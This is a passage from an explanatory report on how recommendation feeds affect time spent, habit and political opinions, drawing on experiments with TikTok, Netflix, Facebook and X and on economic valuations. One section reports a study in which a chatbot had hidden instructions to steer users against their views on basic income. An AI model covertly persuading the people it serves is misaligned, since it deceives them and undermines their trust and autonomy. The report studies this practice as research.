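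Uncertain rewards could also keep people watching. Kuaishou users gave long views to about 26 per cent of recommended videos. If each video is an independent draw, a user who has just skipped six dull ones still has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one worth a long view among the next five. With videos chosen at random, the chance would be 36 per cent. A run of dull videos is therefore no sign that the good ones have run out, and better personalisation gives the user more reason to keep going. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a theory that treats problem use as an addiction, sustained by a near-infinite supply of possible rewards that require almost no effort from the user. None of the experiments below varied the uncertainty on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

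Habits affect how often people open an app more than how long they stay. After enough repetition, a cue such as waking up or waiting for a bus can prompt someone to open the app before she has thought about whether she wants to. A notification is a cue that the company can send whenever it likes. Notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling would also work with a chronological feed, so an experiment has to keep them the same and change only personalisation to measure its effect.

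### Turning personalisation off

In *For you vs. for everyone*, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) studied 88 TikTok users who used their normal feed for a week and then a less personalised one for another week. Participants answered daily surveys and sent screenshots of their usage figures. With the less personalised feed, they used TikTok less often and for less time each day. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less.

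All participants had the normal feed first, and no control group kept it for both weeks. A busier second week, or having to report their own screen time, could therefore explain part of the drop. The sample was small, and a week is too short to show whether people would get used to the plainer feed or move to another app.

The loss of enjoyment also makes the result harder to interpret. Most people find it easy to stop watching something dull, and a company could reduce viewing as much by making its videos load slowly. The normal feed may have been worth more of people's time, so the drop in use doesn't show that personalisation had been overriding their wishes. The increase in felt control is better evidence of a problem, but people may also feel more in control of anything that tempts them less.

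According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a 2022 trial on Douyin, people who went without personalisation for four weeks used the app less afterwards than the control group did, and had a more negative attitude towards it. People who had given up Douyin altogether went back to their usual level of use. The abstract gives no figures. The difference might mean that an unpersonalised feed weakens the habit in a way that abstaining does not. Or the recommender may have had out-of-date information about people who had turned it off, and shown them worse videos when they returned.

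In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) tested whether recommendations make people less patient. Patience here means being willing to give up something now for more later, such as turning down $50 today for $55 next month. They planned laboratory experiments with about 300 Chinese students and four-week field experiments with about 200. A randomly chosen group turned off recommendations in their short-video apps. According to the registry entry, this made participants more patient, but the recommendations affected only men, which the researchers attribute to men's taste for highly stimulating content.

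The entry does not give the size of the effect. Differences between men and women can easily arise by chance, and researchers guard against this by registering their comparisons in advance. Gong and colleagues registered theirs in May 2025, two years after the experiments ended.

### What happens without autoplay

In the Netflix study, researchers randomly divided 76 regular US viewers into two equal groups and had one group turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They then compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17 minutes. Viewers without autoplay left about 24 seconds more between programmes, but the time between sessions did not change. This would be expected if autoplay works by removing stopping cues, since it would then affect only people who are already watching.

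Participants had generally felt in control of their Netflix viewing before the study, so a feature can lengthen sessions without making people feel they have lost control. They disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects, but they did not yet know the study's results. The estimates are uncertain because each group had only 38 people, many of whom shared their accounts. Autoplay typically plays the next episode of a series, so it can prolong viewing with very little personalisation.

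In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested two changes to the TikTok feed. One made users press play to start each video. The other stopped scrolling after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 tried every combination in varying order, using their own accounts on a tablet. A researcher ended each session after 4 to 12 minutes, asked participants how long it had lasted, and gave them a questionnaire about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what they do.

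| Version of the feed | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Manual play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Manual play raised the agency score by about 0.7 standard deviations, a statistically significant increase. Part of this increase may come directly from the extra tapping, because people who have to start every video are bound to feel they are doing more. The small increase with "load more" could easily be due to chance.

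The results for time distortion are weaker. Manual play cut the average error by 71 seconds, but people's errors varied so much that this could be chance too, and Monge Roffarello and De Luca report no significance test for it. Participants also overestimated how long they had been watching, which is surprising because people who lose track of time should underestimate it. *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* (2025) compared 56 students' time estimates after watching short videos and after reading articles, and found no significant difference.

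Participants liked "load more" better than manual play, even though manual play gave them a greater sense of control. One said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along". Giving up control may be what some people want from the app, at least while they are using it.

### Separating habit from self-control problems

Long hours on an app may reflect enjoyment, habit or weak self-control. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They define habit formation as occurring when using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem when they use the app more today than they would have chosen in advance. A habit need not be harmful, but it makes a self-control problem worse because overuse on one day increases the temptation on later days.

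In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones. They assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other:

- The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. If their use stayed low after the payments stopped, that would suggest habit formation.
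- The limit feature let people set a daily maximum for each app, starting the next day. In most cases they could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, and a person with no self-control problem would have little reason to restrict herself.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Recipients still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after it ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the following three weeks. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. About 78 per cent of people with access to the limits set ones that constrained their use and kept them in place to the end. On average, people would pay $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

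Participants predicted their own behaviour fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. People offered the bonus correctly predicted that its effect would outlast the payments. Yet when they learned of the bonus three weeks ahead, they hardly cut down in preparation, although doing so would have made the later reductions easier. They seem to have understood that the apps were habit-forming but not acted on it, so telling people this may achieve little.

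Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31 per cent. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because their model adds the effect of habit. A rough calculation shows how. The after-effect of the bonus shrank from 19 minutes to 12. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, the after-effects would add up to

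19 / (1 − 12/19) ≈ 52 minutes,

or about 0.92 of the original 56-minute reduction. Someone who permanently removes 22 minutes of temptation a day would eventually save another 20 through weaker habits, for a total of about 42. The full model takes more into account and arrives at 48.

By this reasoning, the limit group's savings should have grown by more than half over the 12 weeks, but they declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation. That is plausible, but the observed reduction was 22 minutes, and the other 26 minutes of the estimate depend on the model. The participants had also volunteered after seeing the study advertised on Facebook or Instagram, and they took part early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Adjusting the sample to resemble the US population increased the estimate.

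*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a brief on the same experiment, uses a model to estimate how much time self-control problems add for different people. The estimate is less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32 per cent, and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The bonus improved overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people felt less distracted and better able to concentrate. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not significant.

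Bao's study is the closest to a later check, though it uses a different method and kind of app. Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from the amounts of credit they bought. If buying more at once is cheaper, someone who keeps making small purchases probably did not plan to watch so much. Paying users watched 82.1 per cent more than they had intended, so a planned hour would become about an hour and 49 minutes. People who pay for serial dramas may be unusually keen, and the figure is weak evidence about people scrolling through a free feed.

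Neither study compared personalised feeds with non-personalised ones. Allcott and colleagues' estimate includes time spent in web browsers, so it does not measure the share of use that recommendation algorithms cause.

### Habit or addiction?

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" for any combination of habit formation and self-control problems, even a mild one. Lawyers use the word in thousands of suits against platforms, including one that Meta and Google lost before a Los Angeles jury in March 2026. Some psychologists use it too. *Social Networking Sites and Addiction*, a 2017 review, treats Facebook addiction as one example of a wider problem that also affects Instagram users.

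Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis for social media addiction. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no entry for social media. The World Health Organization lists a gaming disorder. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón names tolerance, withdrawal and negative consequences as three elements of addiction. By that standard, someone addicted to Instagram would need longer and longer sessions to get the same relief, become irritable or low without the app, and suffer for it at work or at home, so checking it in bed every night would not be enough.

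Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most heavy social media use is habit rather than addiction. In their survey of 380 American adults, 18 per cent believed they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2 per cent met the criteria. In an experiment with 824 people, those who first reflected on their own addiction felt less in control of their use and guiltier about it. Calling heavy use an addiction may therefore weaken people's confidence that they can change, although the experiment measured feelings and not later use.

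The choice between "habit" and "addiction" also affects how people try to cut back. Someone with a habit can remove the cues by turning off notifications or putting the phone out of sight, whereas someone with an addiction may need treatment. But the participants' average age was 44, and Rincón reports seeing very serious cases, including school failure, among children and adolescents.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece against the lawsuits, quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi as saying that the word "addiction" may fit people whose use seriously impairs their lives and who still cannot stop. She thinks it is wrong for the vast majority of users. Nesi believes that using the word sparingly strengthens the case against platforms, because calling ordinary users addicts shifts attention from how the apps are designed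 to diagnosing individuals.

Anderson and Wood's 2 per cent and Allcott and colleagues' 31 per cent are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second a share of time. A woman who scrolls for 48 minutes more than she would like each day has a self-control problem, but may still have a job, friends and enough sleep. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, though one sign is far from enough for a diagnosis. Their model can be used to identify people who lose more than 100 minutes a day, but not to estimate how many of them are impaired in the way that Nesi describes.

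### How well limits and reminders work

The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked under favourable conditions. The surveys guided people through choosing a limit, and most people could not cancel it on impulse. Phones already come with similar tools, but few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in settings menus. They are also easy to override, since an iPhone user who reaches her limit can tap "Ignore Limit" and carry on.

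Lukoff and colleagues describe research in which stricter limits reduced screen time more but frustrated people, some of whom stopped using the tool. Users of one program started with difficult restrictions and gradually moved to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones. Castelo and colleagues had the same problem when they blocked mobile internet.

A delay may be a reasonable compromise. Some of Allcott and colleagues' participants had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, and the researchers are now comparing these delays. If Bao's estimate of 11.2 minutes applies to social media, a two-minute wait would usually end while the person was still tempted, and a 20-minute wait would outlast the temptation.

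Reminders leave the decision to the user. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested three kinds on 104 people for a week. After 15 minutes of scrolling, an Android app showed a pop-up suggesting a break, gradually obscured the screen, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. People took a median of 7 seconds to stop with the pop-up, 28 seconds with the vibration and 56 seconds with the obscured screen. The pop-up worked especially well for people with low self-control, but those who ignored it at first soon found it less helpful.

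The study had no condition without a reminder, so it can't show how much scrolling the pop-up prevented. The pop-up probably did make people stop, because half of all sessions are unlikely to have ended within those seven seconds by coincidence. But people may have started again soon afterwards. In about 14 per cent of cases they returned within five minutes for another session of at least 15 minutes, and the app did not record shorter ones. A week is also too short to tell whether people would learn to dismiss the pop-up. A reminder inside the feed can even increase use, as the celebrity bedtime videos did late at night.

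People can also try to make a feed less tempting by giving feedback on what they do not want to see. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, audited how TikTok responds to this feedback. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, it changed the feed, but the effect faded unless users kept repeating the feedback.

Time limits don't help people who want to change what they watch. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About a third of their goals concerned watching less, and about half concerned the kind of videos they watched. The researchers then asked 46 people who wanted to change their use to try three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened with recommendations, another opened with a search box, and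 the third let people switch between the two.

With a switch, people felt more in control, were more satisfied and kept closer to their goals, even though it could have made it too easy to give in. They liked being able to search for what they came for and then look at recommendations.

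## Whether feed algorithms change political opinions

Researchers have run several large randomised experiments on whether feed algorithms change political opinions. Nobody has established that a commercial recommender changes people's taste in books or videos, but opinions are easier to test because researchers can survey people before and after changing their feeds, without relying on what the platform happened to show.

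### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Their views on issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own) did not change significantly.

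Some of these changes may have offset each other. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of Facebook posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. People also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms.

A companion experiment tested whether feeds polarise people by surrounding them with like-minded people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 to 36 per cent for a randomly chosen group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

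The change may have been too small to matter. Only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw was political, and a little over half of that, or about four posts in every hundred, came from like-minded sources. Cutting those four by a third removes only one or two.

Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or political advertisements. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that six weeks without political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

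Critics questioned the studies' timing and Meta's role in them. Stars and Stripes (2023) quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, many users had already joined huge groups that would flood a chronological feed with questionable posts, and that Meta had introduced some of its strongest election protections. Meta could not block publication, but Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess its rigour, concluded that the company had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous.

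The chronological-feed experiment switched off the algorithm for people who were already used to it, so it could not show how the algorithm had affected them when they first encountered it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov. About 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

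People who had to change feeds were compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and positive numbers for opinions mean more conservative ones:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
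| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current events combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party identity and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on each set of opinions, but not on party identity or hostility. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table.

The second result is not due to a lack of data. About 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with about 1,200 on the chronological one, so the estimates for switching the algorithm off are more precise than those for switching it on. For all opinions combined, the margin of error is roughly ±0.04. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been about −0.12, well outside that range.

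The effects of switching the algorithm on are less certain because they come from the smaller group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for all opinions combined runs from 0.04 to 0.21. About 15 per cent of participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, which probably made the measured effects a little smaller.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. On average, the algorithmic feed contained about 17 conservative and 33 liberal posts, compared with 15 and 32 in the chronological feed. The mix of sources differed more. The algorithmic feed had 11 posts from news organisations and 27 from political activists, compared with 27 and 22 in the chronological feed.

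People then began to follow some of the accounts they had discovered. Among those who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. The increase in follows of political activists came entirely from follows of conservative activists.

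Suppose the algorithm shows a woman a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she goes back to the chronological feed, his posts will still appear, because that feed shows the accounts she follows. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years may have followed dozens of accounts this way. Switching it off stops new suggestions, but posts from those accounts will keep appearing.

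The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference. The comparison relies on the minority of participants who ran the extension, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

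This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who chose that feed may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. Opinions can also last without reminders from a feed. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for one group and then off again for half of them.

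The same explanation could apply to Facebook and Instagram, where people in the chronological group kept the friends, pages and groups they already had. No experiment on either platform has introduced the algorithm to people who had not been using it.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which posts affect people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the position of one kind of post on X. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. A post qualified if it showed at least four of eight such features.

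The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that either change equals about three years of the long-term trend in US polarisation. Both differences have a margin of error of about two points, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large.

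The first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23 per cent more, yet the effects were surprisingly about the same size. The added posts agreed with the reader's politics, which may have made them more persuasive, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Short surveys inside the feed found that hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder, by about four or five points out of 100. These effects did not show up in the survey after the experiment. About 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the study, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*) that the extension did not remove anything, partly because of concerns about censorship. People who scrolled far enough could still find the hostile posts.

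The evidence on engagement is less clear. The earlier version of the paper found no significant change in time spent or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

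- The first favoured posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same but also moved insults and outrage down.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

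Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-point change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

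All five rankings seemed to reduce polarisation, but only two had a statistically significant effect individually. The ranking that moved insults down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044. The researchers could not tell whether any ranking worked better than the others. Trust in other people rose slightly, while support for political violence, empathy for the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

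The new rankings reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Less polarising feeds therefore do not always reduce engagement. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes had the largest effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the project, suggests that news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read. It adds that the team had little chance to test the rankings on users first.

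People may therefore like a feed less even though it makes them less hostile. The ranking that moved insults down may avoid this conflict, since it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's experience.

### Covert and open persuasion by a chatbot

A feed selects other people's arguments, whereas a chatbot can argue for itself and respond to objections. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided people at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

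- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

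| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that share | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. For 40 per cent of its users, the subject never came up. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

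Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert arguments changed the opinions of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose chats offered few, but their opinions did not change more.

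The open conversation had an advantage because the survey measured opinions straight afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot made people more positive about social media, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 after three weeks, six times the covert effect.

Although the covert chatbot argued with restraint, people who used it were slightly more likely than the control group to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably change more opinions but also lose more users.

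The X algorithm's effect of 0.12 standard deviations was more than three times the covert chatbot's. One likely reason is that about half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, so users did not have to raise a subject themselves. They could also follow people whose arguments they liked and keep hearing from them. The comparison is rough, since the experiments covered different opinions, and the X effect appeared only among people who had previously used the chronological feed.

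### What small averages can hide

An average effect of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.03, or that one person in 20 moved by 0.6 and the rest did not move. The experiments are usually too small to show which happened. On X, the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to test such differences reliably. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between the parties.

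Small effects might also add up over years. If every seven weeks on X's algorithm moved opinions by another 0.12, a year would move them by almost 0.9 standard deviations. The published averages suggest that this does not happen:

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm for seven weeks | Used the algorithm before and during the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 38% | 43% | 43% |
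| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33% | 41% | 41% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, as one would expect if most of the effect came early and then levelled off. However, the groups had chosen their original feeds, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert chatbot's effect grew from week to week, and six months of alternative rankings did not have a clearly larger effect than Piccardi's one week. These findings do not rule out slower changes over many years, especially in people who join a platform when they are young.

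Experiments on individuals also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. In the 2020 experiment, a person with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Milli and colleagues, who audited Twitter's ranking, point out that such experiments cannot measure how an algorithm changes what people choose to post. If outraged posts bring politicians a larger audience, they may write more of them, and users will see them whichever feed they use.

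Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and creators would have a reason to be more constructive. They also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but creators might instead learn to write hostile posts that the ranking scores as constructive.

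A feed can also change what people believe about others without changing their own opinions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and almost 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

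The people who take part in these experiments are unusual too. In one of the 2020 Facebook experiments, only 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to participate, and the control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey but only 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the people who stayed may not be typical.

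This could bias the results in either direction. Heavy users see more of whatever the algorithm promotes, which should increase its effect, but those who follow politics closely may have firmer opinions, which would reduce it. The feed would probably have less effect on people who rarely use X. It may still affect them indirectly, because journalists and politicians use X and repeat its arguments elsewhere, as the philosopher Belén Laspra notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

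### Influence and manipulation

The X experiment is strong evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but not that it manipulates people, since honest arguments change opinions too. It is also little evidence of what X intended. In the same collection of expert comments, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted posts that got a lot of engagement, which happened to be more conservative in that setting, and that the change in opinions was a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk's politics are therefore less likely to fully explain the tilt, though they could have added to it. A by-product of this kind is not manipulation on accounts that require an intention to exploit people, but it could be on Klenk's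 account, where all that matters is whether the company cared if its method gave people reasons.

The chatbot experiment shows why the size of an effect is a poor measure of manipulation. The covert chatbot was much closer to manipulation because its designers hid its purpose, but it barely changed people's opinions. The open conversation changed them ten times as much, even though people could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. To judge whether that conversation was manipulative, researchers would have to check whether its arguments were accurate and fair.

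The same concern applies to rankings designed to reduce hostility. Participants in these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, but a platform could make a similar change for millions of people without asking, and most would probably not notice. The platform could reduce that concern by announcing the change, explaining which posts it moves, and letting people switch it off.

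## How economists weigh the value of feeds against their harms

Economists try to measure the benefits and harms of a feed on one scale, usually money. The company's gain shows up in its accounts. The users' gain is harder to measure because most feeds have no price to indicate what they are worth.

### What the company earns

A free platform sells space between posts to advertisers, so its revenue depends on how long users stay, how many advertisements they see and what each one sells for. If a user sees 30 advertisements a day and advertisers pay $7 per thousand views, she brings in 21 cents a day. Better recommendations that keep her there 5 per cent longer would earn the company about one more cent a day, provided she sees advertisements at the same rate. Across 200 million such users, that would be more than $750 million a year.

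An increase of 5 per cent is realistic. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had led people to spend 5 per cent more time on Facebook and 10 per cent more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. It also said that Reels, its short-video format, was bringing in more than $50 billion a year, about a quarter of the company's revenue at the time. Recommendation doesn't account for all of that revenue, because if Reels picked videos at random, some people would keep watching and others would see advertisements elsewhere in the apps.

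Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26 per cent more than a year earlier. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company showed 10 per cent more advertisements and charged 14 per cent more for each. These increases account for nearly all the growth, since 1.10 × 1.14 is about 1.25. Longer viewing makes room for more advertisements, but prices also depend on how well Meta targets them and how much advertisers want to spend. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives an average of 3.64 billion daily users, so Meta's revenue was about $6 a month per user.

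Subscription services gain from recommendations because people who keep finding things to watch are less likely to cancel, even though an extra hour of viewing earns nothing on a plan without advertisements. In 2015, when Netflix was much smaller than it is now, two of its executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year, largely by reducing cancellations.

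### What users would want to be paid to leave

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what she pays for it. Economists estimate it for a free app by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give up the app for a month. The smallest amount a user would take is called her willingness to accept.

People may exaggerate if they think they are bargaining, so researchers often draw the offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the user's stated minimum, she gets the full offer and has to leave the app. Otherwise she keeps the app and gets no money. If a month of Instagram is worth $40 to her, her best answer is $40. If she says $60 and the offer is $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $20 and the offer is $30, she gives up Instagram for $10 less than it is worth to her.

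Asking what people would pay to use an app gives a very different figure from asking what they would accept to give it up. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked both questions in a US survey, without real payments. Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but wanted $99 to stop. People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but often only about twice as much. Sunstein suspects that many people gave low figures in protest at paying for something that had always been free. Some may also think they are wasting their time on Facebook.

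The payment people ask for can also be a poor measure of how much an app benefits them:

- Habit can raise it, because the first days without an app may be the hardest. Part of the payment then covers the discomfort of stopping.
- Self-control problems can push it either way. Someone who doesn't recognise her problem may ask for a lot because she expects to miss the app. Someone who does may ask for very little, because the experiment would help her stop. Such problems account for nearly a third of use by one estimate, so the distortion could be large.
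- Fear of missing out raises it, because leaving alone means losing touch with people who stay. That loss exists only because the others use the app.

### What happened when people left

Researchers can check these valuations by paying people to leave a platform and seeing how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to Sunstein's summary, they recruited 2,743 users, whose median price for leaving was $100. They paid a randomly chosen half of those with a price under $102 to deactivate their accounts.

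People who left Facebook for the experiment spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a figure that Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) cite in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

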